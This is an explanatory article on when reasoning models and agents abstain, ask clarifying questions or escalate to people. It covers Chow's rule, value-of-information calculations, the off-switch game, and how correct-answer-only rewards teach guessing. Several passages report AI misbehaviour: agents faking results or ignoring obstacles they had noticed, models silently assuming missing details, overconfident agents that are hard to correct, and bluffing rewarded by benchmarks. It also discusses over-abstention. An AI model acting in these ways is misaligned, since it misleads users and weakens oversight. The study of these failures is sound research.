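# Abstention and asking for help in reasoning models and agents

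## Reasoning models, agents and the alternatives to pressing on

In artificial intelligence, abstention means openly withholding an answer or an action, for instance by replying "I don't know". A system can also admit failure, stop, or ask someone for help. These options are useful when carrying on would probably lead to a wrong answer or an unwanted action. Researchers first studied this choice in programs that answer single questions. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed that research shortly before two newer kinds of system became common: language models that write at length before they answer, and language models that carry out whole tasks for a user.

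### Reasoning models

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, which is intermediate text containing trial calculations, checks and restarts. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*, with enough detail to show how the method works.

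DeepSeek-AI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The questions had answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a definite result and programming problems with test cases. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A fixed rule rewarded a correct final answer, and added a reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training procedure then calculated each response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the 16, and adjusted the model to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The procedure ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each.

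The model was trained with an outcome reward, which scored only the final answer and the format of the response, and it had no written solutions to copy. This training produced long chains of thought. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its responses grew longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches. The reward did not encourage abstention, because "I don't know" contains no correct answer and so earns no more than a wrong answer.

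### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as running code or sending an email. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this work as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The system has four parts: the model, the tools, the environment (the files, websites and accounts within reach) and the harness (the software and instructions around the model). A harness for expense claims might, for example, forbid any submission that the user has not confirmed. Whether an agent stops or continues therefore depends partly on the harness, which the model's training does not change.

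A user can spot a chatbot's mistake on the screen and ignore it, but an agent's mistake may be a deleted record or a payment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) add in *Designing for Doubt* that when an agent leaves an assumption unchecked, all its later steps build on it. They also note that an agent that proceeds in doubt usually does so silently, which leaves no record of what it lacked and gives no one a chance to step in.

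Irreversible actions are rare so far, by one count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. About 0.8% looked irreversible, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the job. A long job may contain dozens of calls, so the share of jobs with at least one irreversible step is probably higher than 0.8%.

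### Five alternatives in one travel booking

Suppose a user tells an agent to book travel for "the Berlin meeting", and the calendar lists two, one on the 4th and one on the 18th. The instruction is underspecified, meaning that it omits or leaves ambiguous something the agent needs in order to do what the user wants. An agent that presses on picks a date, perhaps the nearer one, buys a ticket and reports success. If the two meetings are equally likely, the ticket will be for the wrong day half the time.

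The agent could instead ask which date the user means. This is a clarifying question, a request for information missing from the instruction, and a one-word reply lets the agent continue. If the job runs overnight and nobody is there to reply, the agent can abstain by buying nothing and leaving a message that two meetings fit the description. The trip remains unbooked, but the user knows why.

Other problems appear only after the work has started. For example, the user may have confirmed the 18th, but the airline's website rejects the company card three times. Admitting that the attempt failed means reporting that no flight is booked, instead of sending an itinerary that looks confirmed. In another case, the agent has booked the flight and opens the invitation to look for a hotel near the venue, but finds that the organisers have moved the meeting online. Stopping midway means leaving the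 hotel unbooked and explaining why.

Finally, the only seat left may cost twice what company policy allows. The agent has all the information it needs but lacks the authority to spend the money, so it sets out the options and asks a person to decide. Escalation is the wider term for passing a decision or an obstacle to a person during a task, by asking them for information, for permission or to take over. A clarifying question asked mid-task is one form of escalation.

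Missing information and missing authority call for different messages. In the scheme of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, an agent that lacks a required detail should ask for that detail and nothing else, while an agent that lacks authority should state the consequences of the step and request explicit approval. They add a third case, in which the agent cannot confirm the state of the world. For example, if an airline's page freezes just after payment, the agent should check once whether a reservation exists, and hand over to a person if the check doesn't settle the question. In all three cases, the agent holds off on the next action and the task stays open.

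Papers differ in what they count as abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) includes "I don't know", hedging and requests for clarification. In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a response that expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question can also count. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter because it studies agents. To be counted as abstaining, an agent must explicitly refuse or ask by the time it finishes. It gets no credit for stopping silently or for taking the critical action while expressing doubts about it. Abstention rates from these papers are therefore hard to compare.

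All of them also account for the opposite fault, over-abstention, which is abstaining when the model could have answered or acted correctly. For example, an agent might ask which Berlin meeting the user means when the calendar has only one.

### Unanswerable, unknown and forbidden

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining by where they lie: in the question, in the model, or in human values.

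An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as it stands, because information is missing or contradictory. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give and states the prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. A stronger model would do no better, but the owner can fix the question by adding the weight.

Other questions have a good answer that this particular model cannot produce. One model may fail to name the capital of a small country or solve a hard but well-posed integral when another model can, and looking the answer up may be enough. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, makes the same distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic unknown knowledge, although its model-agnostic class covers only what no human knows, which is narrower than everything unanswerable. Researchers building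 a test can make a question unanswerable by deleting the dog's weight and label it once for every model, but they have to check each model separately to establish whether a question is unknown to it.

A model that solves problems well may still fail to notice when one is impossible. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and used a language model to build contradictions into some of them. Google's Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of the 60 sound problems but flagged only 21.2% of the 47 contradictory ones. The same model flagged at least 90% of the impossible cases in six sets of logic puzzles, so its weakness was specific to the mathematics problems.

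For agents, the counterpart of an unanswerable question is an infeasible task, one that cannot be completed with the tools, permissions or information the agent has. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The paper distinguishes feasibility, which is a property of the task, from success, which also depends on the agent. An agent may be right to attempt a feasible task and still fail at it.

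Refusing a harmful request is different from abstaining because of uncertainty. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know how, and greater knowledge would make the refusal more important. Wen and colleagues count such refusals as abstention, while Kirichenko and colleagues exclude them to study uncertainty alone. The narrower usage is more convenient here because a model that strictly refuses dangerous requests can still be careless about answering questions when it doesn't know the answer.

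When the obstacle is the model's own limits, whether it should answer depends on how likely it is to be right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A model that reports 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the wrong answers. The answering threshold is the probability of being right above which answering is worth more than abstaining, and it depends on how bad a mistake would be.

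### Having a sign, acting on it, telling the user

Psychologists make the same division in metacognition, between monitoring one's own thinking and steering it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this division to language models and notes that a model may represent the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. An agent also has a duty to inform the user, so when the calendar lists two Berlin meetings, it can go wrong in three ways. It may never open the calendar, or may overlook the second entry, and so have no sign that anything is wrong. It may notice both entries and buy a ticket anyway. Or it may make a defensible guess without telling the user that it guessed.

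In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain even when their internal activations indicate that a problem is unanswerable. They gave five open models mathematics problems that lacked necessary information, with an explicit instruction to reply "I don't know" in such cases. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 16.9% of the problems and the best, Qwen3-14B, on 54.2%. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could tell answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. When the researchers interrupted models that would otherwise have reasoned until they hit the length limit and asked for an immediate answer, more than half of the cases could yield a correct abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues, who studied models of similar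 and somewhat larger size, found that the first quarter or so of the written chain of thought was enough to identify the missing information.

A classifier's success shows that a researcher can extract the information, but not that the model can use it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that, in a simple simulated grid world, editing an agent's written reasoning strongly redirected the actions it preferred, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisively it acted had much less effect. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence does control abstention when models recall facts. It leaves open whether the same holds when doubt is spread over a long chain of thought.

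The most direct measurement for agents comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 64 computer tasks with a built-in obstacle and a formal way to abandon them. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks and handled 26 correctly, which required it to avoid faking a result, abandon the task itself and give the right reason. It therefore failed to act on an obstacle it had identified in at most 28 tasks, since in some of those it may have stopped but given the wrong reason.

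A model can succeed or fail at informing the user regardless of how well it handles the task. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, whereas Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. A traveller who relies on public transport might book a room based on such a plan, then discover that it assumes a car. Even a model with sound internal probabilities can mislead in this way, because the user sees only its words, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that words and probabilities can be calibrated to different degrees. A model can also act wrongly but report the result candidly. In the agent tests of *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues observed models that cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and then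 told the user that the rebooking had failed.

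## When stopping or asking is worth its cost

The threshold for answering depends on the value of each outcome. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is more than 0 when p exceeds the threshold L/(1 + L). The threshold is one half when L is 1 and three quarters when L is 3. When L is 0, the threshold is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making.

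This is Chow's rule. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit it to a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern-recognition programs that could reject an input instead of classifying it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive an equivalent rule from costs alone. A correct action costs nothing, handing the decision to a person costs that person some time, and a wrong action costs more. The agent should act when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a handover, the threshold is 75%. This matches the threshold for L = 3 because abstaining then scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 4 points less.

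To apply the rule, a program only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. With an 80% threshold, for example, it makes the same decision at 88% as at 96% (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). But an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold changes the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

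### Asking as a third choice

An agent that abstains gives up the reward, but an agent that asks may still earn it. In the earlier example of the user with two Berlin meetings, suppose the calendar makes one meeting more likely, so the agent has a 70% chance of having read the request correctly. The right booking is worth 10, a wrong one loses 20, and a question loses 1 for the user's time and attention. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 if the reply makes clear which meeting the user meant.

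If the agent could only book or do nothing, it should book, because booking has an expected value of 1 and doing nothing has a value of 0. With only those two options, booking is better whenever the agent's chance of being right is above 67%. Once it can also ask, which is worth 9, it should book without asking only if that chance is above 96.7%. Being able to ask for a small penalty therefore greatly raises the confidence the agent needs before acting.

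Now suppose the agent has a 97% chance of being right and the ticket is refundable, so a mistake loses only 2. Acting is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 2 = 9.64 and asking is still worth 9, so the agent should book. Asking would reduce the value by 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.36.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general calculation, which comes from 1960s decision theory. For each possible reply to a question, the agent finds the best action it could take after hearing that reply and estimates the action's value. It averages these values, weighted by how likely each reply is, and subtracts the value of the best action it could take now. The question's net value is this difference minus a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action.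 For example, there's no point in asking whether the user prefers an aisle seat if only a middle seat is left.

Sometimes an agent is unsure whether the user wants help at all, and then even a question can be unwelcome. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from an open email how likely the user was to want an appointment. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked, or filled in the calendar entry. With the booking's numbers, and a loss of 1 for an unwanted question and 20 for an unwanted booking, the agent should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the booking is below 10%, ask if it is between 10% and 95%, and book if it is above 95%.

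### Overconfidence and the off switch

These calculations use the agent's own estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose the estimate is 99% but the true chance is 70%. The agent values booking without asking at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, which is more than the 9 for asking, so it books. Booking is really worth 1, so the user loses 8 on average. A better decision rule would not help, because the agent compared its options correctly and only its estimate was wrong. The opposite error loses much less in this example. An agent that is 99% likely to be right but estimates 70% will ask, and end up with 9 instead of 9.7.

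DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, and they found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studied a small model that can hand a problem to a stronger one partway through its reasoning. His bound on the cost of bad handovers depends on how well calibrated the small model's estimate is, and he concludes that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated handover rule.

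Deference to people also depends on doubt in a well-known model of whether a machine would let someone turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot tries to benefit a person but is unsure how much she would value a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she either allows it or presses the switch. A rational person allows only actions that benefit her. With the booking's numbers, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 1 for acting. (It is worth less than a clarifying question because she can veto the wrong ticket but has no way to name the right one.)

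If the robot is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the person will press the switch by mistake makes acting better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people make mistakes, the robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain. But in the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

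### Hard cases

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the harm from an early irreversible step includes any later harm that follows from it, because the step can rule out later corrections. Committing early also gives up the chance to decide later with better information. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this point to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has value in itself when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. The paper concludes that ordinary expected-value calculations lead to committing too early.

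That criticism applies to expected-value calculations that leave out waiting as an option. At 70%, booking now has an expected value of 1, compared with 0 for never booking. But if an email confirming the date will arrive tomorrow and a day's delay lowers the value by 1, waiting has an expected value of 9 and doesn't interrupt anyone. Including waiting in the calculation therefore makes it the best of the three options.

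Under a model specification that *SIGMA* (2026) reproduces, a model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when the consequences could be irreversible. One reason given is that missed opportunities usually come up again. Another is that drastic action often feels most justified when caution matters most. The second reason effectively makes the rule a safeguard against overconfidence, since a model cannot correct for an error in its estimate that it hasn't noticed.

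An agent can sometimes take a reversible step instead of stopping or asking. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish between asking, searching without changing anything, making a change that the agent can undo, and making one that it can't. They score each move by its chance of success, minus penalties for interaction and for irreversible actions that lack the required authorisation. They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted move from each, which gave 3,115 outcomes. A small model trained on these outcomes then chose moves for an agent built on Qwen3-4B, and raised its overall score by up to 0.0575. They ran each move only once, so lucky guesses count as good decisions in the training data.

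If the user is away, a question may get no reply. Suppose the agent can wait until a deadline and then fall back on its best guess, which is worth 1 when it has a 70% chance of being right. If the chance of a reply is r, asking is worth 10r + (1 − r) − 1, or 9r. That beats acting at once if r is above one in nine, so asking can be worthwhile even when a reply is unlikely. But if the fare rises by 5 while the agent waits, the chance of a reply has to be above two in three. Horvitz built a simple version of this into LookOut, which waited longer for a reply when the user seemed more likely to want the service, and withdrew the question if no reply came.

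Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. By Shaikh's formula, an agent that is about to answer should ask only if its own chance of being right is below q − (loss from asking ÷ loss from an error), where q is the helper's chance of being right. In the booking example, the loss from an error is 30, the difference between gaining 10 and losing 20. If the user certainly knows the date, the threshold is 96.7%, as before. If the user is right three times in four, the threshold falls to 71.7%, so an agent with a 70% chance of being right should still ask, but only by a small margin. If the user is right seven times in ten, the threshold is 66.7%, and the same agent should answer without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

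Shaikh's formula assumes that the helper's answer replaces the agent's. In practice, each may know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who knows which version of an operating system she is running, and an assistant that knows which version a file-deletion script was written for. Running the wrong script can crash the computer or do nothing useful. If she can only approve or veto, always waiting for her gives an average reward of 1. The best policy gives 1.75: the assistant runs a script for the older version at once, because its failures are mild, and waits for her decision on a script for the newer one. If the two could tell each other what they know, the average would be 2. So an agent that asks for permission should also report what it has found out.

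Several small risks can together justify asking the user. Suppose a trip has twenty details and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. With the values in the booking example, no single detail justifies a question. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty details are right is only 67%, and if any one mistake spoils the trip, booking is worth almost nothing. Twenty separate questions would cost 20, twice the value of the trip. A single message listing all twenty assumptions would be worth sending even if it cost the user 4.

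Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, though they acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated. They tested their method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of the tuned alternatives. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

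Finally, a mistake may also harm people other than the user. Suppose the agent is moving the Berlin meeting and is 95% sure of the new date. A mistake would mean a loss of 2 for the user and 18 in total for the other attendees. Acting is worth 9.4 if the agent counts only the user's loss, so it goes ahead, but 8.5 if it counts everyone's, so it should ask. Horvitz defines the value of an action as its value for the user, which leaves out the attendees. Asking the user doesn't fully solve this, because someone who bears a tenth of the loss may approve too easily. It may be better to ask the organiser.

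### Who sets the costs

One objection is that nobody knows these costs. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, largely agree. They call it impractical to set penalties that reflect real harms, because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. They propose instead that the instructions state a threshold, even an arbitrary one, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Several national exams already state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions.

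The people who bear the costs or run the system can also set the threshold. LookOut's users could set the value of each outcome or set the two thresholds directly. A company can measure some costs itself. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a content-moderation study, calculated the cost of human review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay, and set it at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error. By Chow's rule, a company with these costs should accept any label that is more than 36% likely to be right. Including harm to posters or readers in the cost of an error raises that threshold.

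An agent that sometimes asks and sometimes acts has a threshold for asking, which implies a relative weight for errors and requests even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated this threshold in eight models released by early 2026. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, with a note on how accurate each prediction was likely to be. The accuracy at which a model handed over half of its decisions was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. In effect, GPT-5-mini treated an error as about twice as bad as a handover and GPT-5-nano as about eleven times as bad, though nobody had chosen either figure.

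Telling a model how much worse an error is than a handover helps, but not reliably. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as a handover, it decided correctly whether to hand over 63.9% of the time, up from 62.0%. With extended reasoning switched on as well, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with the same two changes. Training can make a model more responsive to a stated target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B to follow an accuracy target written in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

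A deployer who can't estimate how much harm errors do may still know how many questions its staff can handle in a day. It can then cap the rate of abstention, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does. The weakness is that the cap stays the same on days when most cases are doubtful.

Rough cost estimates are often good enough. At 70% confidence, asking is better than booking until a question costs 9, so a deployer who estimated the cost at 8 instead of 1 would still make the right choice. At 96% confidence, estimating it at 1.3 instead of 1 would wrongly switch the decision from asking to booking, but the two options are so close in value that the mistake loses only 0.2. Rough estimates are least useful for rare, very large losses with no known limit. For these, a fixed rule that the agent must get approval is safer than a calculation.

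## Why rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to guess

The usual outcome reward for a reasoning model is 1 for an answer that matches the reference solution and 0 for anything else. That sets L at 0 in Chow's rule, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

That establishes which behaviour the reward favours. The argument that training actually produces it has four premises:

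1. "I don't know" never earns the reward, and a guess sometimes does.
2. Training strengthens responses that score above the average of their group and weakens those that score below it.
3. Every training problem has an answer, so abstaining never matches the reference.
4. The habit that a model acquires on these problems carries over to other questions.

Anyone can check the claims about the reward, the update and the problem set by reading a training recipe. Only experiments can show whether guessing carries over to other kinds of questions, because a model might learn to attempt every competition problem and still say "I don't know" when someone asks for the population of an obscure village.

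### One group of eight responses

Suppose the training procedure samples eight responses to a hard problem. One guess is right, five are wrong, and two responses say "I don't know". Only the right guess earns a reward of 1, so the average is 1/8. The right guess has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = +7/8. Each of the other seven responses, whether wrong or an abstention, has an advantage of −1/8.

The six guesses have a combined advantage of 7/8 − 5/8 = 2/8, an average of about +0.04 per guess, while each abstention has an advantage of −0.125. The update therefore makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely, even though five of the six guesses were wrong. It reinforces whatever the right guess did, including committing to an answer, but does not make the model more likely to repeat the five wrong answers.

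Abstention cannot make up the loss in another group, because it earns 0 and a group's average is never below 0, so its advantage is never above 0. If all eight responses fail, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect. With a one-in-six chance of being right, six guesses all miss about a third of the time. Some recipes also divide the advantages by the spread of scores in the group, which changes their size but not their sign.

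The same result holds on average over many groups. If the model abstains with probability a, and its guesses are right with probability p, its average reward is (1 − a)p, which rises as a falls. Training therefore reduces the model's tendency to abstain at a rate proportional to p × a × (1 − a). This rate is highest where the model wavers between answering and abstaining and has a good chance of being right, and it is zero where a guess never succeeds. The formula alone predicts that abstention disappears on problems the model can sometimes solve, where abstaining was least useful. Abstention would decline on hopeless or unanswerable questions only if the habit of guessing spread to them from other problems.

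Rewarding only correct answers has a sensible purpose in training, which is to make the model attempt hard problems. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and a model that abstained on every hard problem would never produce the solutions it learns from. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, accepts similar scoring for writing new software features, where an attempt that might not work is still useful, but objects to it for factual knowledge, where a made-up answer has no such value.

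### Four small models and a set of impossible problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether the habit of guessing spreads. They used four open models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters (its adjustable values), and all four are tiny by current standards. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Their method, proximal policy optimisation, compares each response's score with a predicted score instead of a group average, but an abstention still earns 0 and falls short whenever the predicted score is above 0.

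The researchers then needed questions on which abstaining was correct. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable math problems by deleting a key fact, making one ambiguous, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. In one original problem, a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 is written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version doesn't say that the list starts with 1, so many lists fit. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers, which gave a list from 27 to 44, and answered 37. That answer fits the conditions, but so does 7.

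The tests included 246 altered problems that people had verified, 600 unanswerable school-level word problems, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

Abstention fell in all four models on all three sets. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other rates after training were 1% or lower. The fall on the factual questions is the best evidence that the effect spreads beyond mathematics, because the training contained only mathematics. But the models were already poor at abstaining before training, when their rates averaged over the three sets were between 0 and 20%.

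To discourage guessing, Shi and colleagues kept the scoring at 1 or 0 but replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. On sound problems, abstaining still earned nothing. The table compares training on sound problems alone with training on the mixture. The first three columns of figures show how often each model abstained, and the last shows its accuracy on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

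| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions | AMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Accuracy fell most on the AMC set. On four other sets of solvable problems, it changed by anywhere from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 5. The AMC set has only 40 problems, although its results are averaged over eight runs. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model lost points by abstaining on problems it could have solved or by answering them wrongly.

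With 10% of the problems replaced, the smallest model lost the most accuracy on the AMC problems and learned almost nothing about abstaining on mathematics. With 30% replaced, its average abstention rate on the three unanswerable sets rose from about 15% to about 90%, while its accuracy on solvable problems held at around 49%. Training at 10% probably failed because the model hardly ever said "I don't know", which left almost no abstentions to reward.

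Raising the share of unanswerable problems can also lead a model to abstain on problems it could solve. If a model cannot tell unanswerable problems from solvable ones, abstaining earns u on average and guessing earns (1 − u)p, where u is the share of unanswerable problems and p is the chance of answering a solvable one correctly. Abstaining is therefore better when p is below u/(1 − u), which is 11% when u is 10%, 43% when u is 30%, and 100% when u is 50%. At 50%, such a model would do best to abstain on everything. Real models can partly tell the difference, but their average accuracy on solvable problems still fell at 50%, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

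The evidence for the repair has two weaknesses. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 altered problems, only 87% were properly unanswerable, so the training sometimes rewarded giving up on a problem that had an answer. More seriously, all five sets of answerable questions were mathematics. The model abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, and the researchers conclude that it recognised that nobody could answer them. But it may instead have begun to say "I don't know" to most factual questions. Testing it on answerable factual questions would have shown which explanation was right.

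The repair also doesn't help with questions that have an answer the model is unlikely to find. If the model has a 2% chance of solving such a question, it still gets no reward for abstaining. Changing that requires a different reward, such as the partial credit for "I don't know" that reduced wrong answers in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026).

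### More attempts, and tests that reward them

Larger models show the same shift towards answering, which Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call attempt inflation in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They counted the factual questions to which each model gave no usable answer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason left 63. The count fell from 1,136 to 103 for the 14B models, and from 480 to 81 between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Not all of these are abstentions, because the counts include any response from which no answer could be extracted.

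The Qwen models attempted more questions, but not because they had better knowledge. On questions that every model of a given size attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0% at 14B and from 17.4% to 17.1% at 32B. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 27.5% to 34.6%, but its accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted.

Two of the models in Tu and colleagues' table, at 14B and 32B, learned to reason by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, without any reward. They left 102 and 76 questions unanswered, about the same as the models trained by reinforcement learning. The argument from group averages can't directly explain this, because their training didn't compare responses within a group. The imitated solutions came from a model that had already gone through outcome-reward training, and they nearly always end in an answer, so a model can pick up the habit of answering from examples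 as well as from rewards. Training only on problems that have answers may therefore matter more than the update rule.

Guessing also gives a model an advantage after training, when developers compare models. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the rest and scores 60 with no wrong answers. The other guesses, is right one time in ten, and scores 64 with 36 wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact) examined whether popular benchmarks grade answers simply as right or wrong and whether an abstention can earn any credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, including the programming test SWE-bench and the academic test Humanity's Last Exam. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that when another language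 model does the grading, it may occasionally accept a wrong bluff. Even a guess with no chance of being right then has a positive expected score.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a stated confidence threshold to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Most earlier work had built separate hallucination tests that penalize errors. A model that does well on one of these tests still loses points when it abstains on mainstream benchmarks, so adding more separate tests leaves most of the incentive to guess in place.

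### Whether current models have to guess

AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. The October 2026 version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without tools. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and counts abstentions as zero. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. A model with 20 wrong answers, 20 abstentions and no partly correct answers has a rate of 50%.

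The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows how many answers such rates represent. Some of its figures are calculated from the published accuracy, rates and net scores.

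| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
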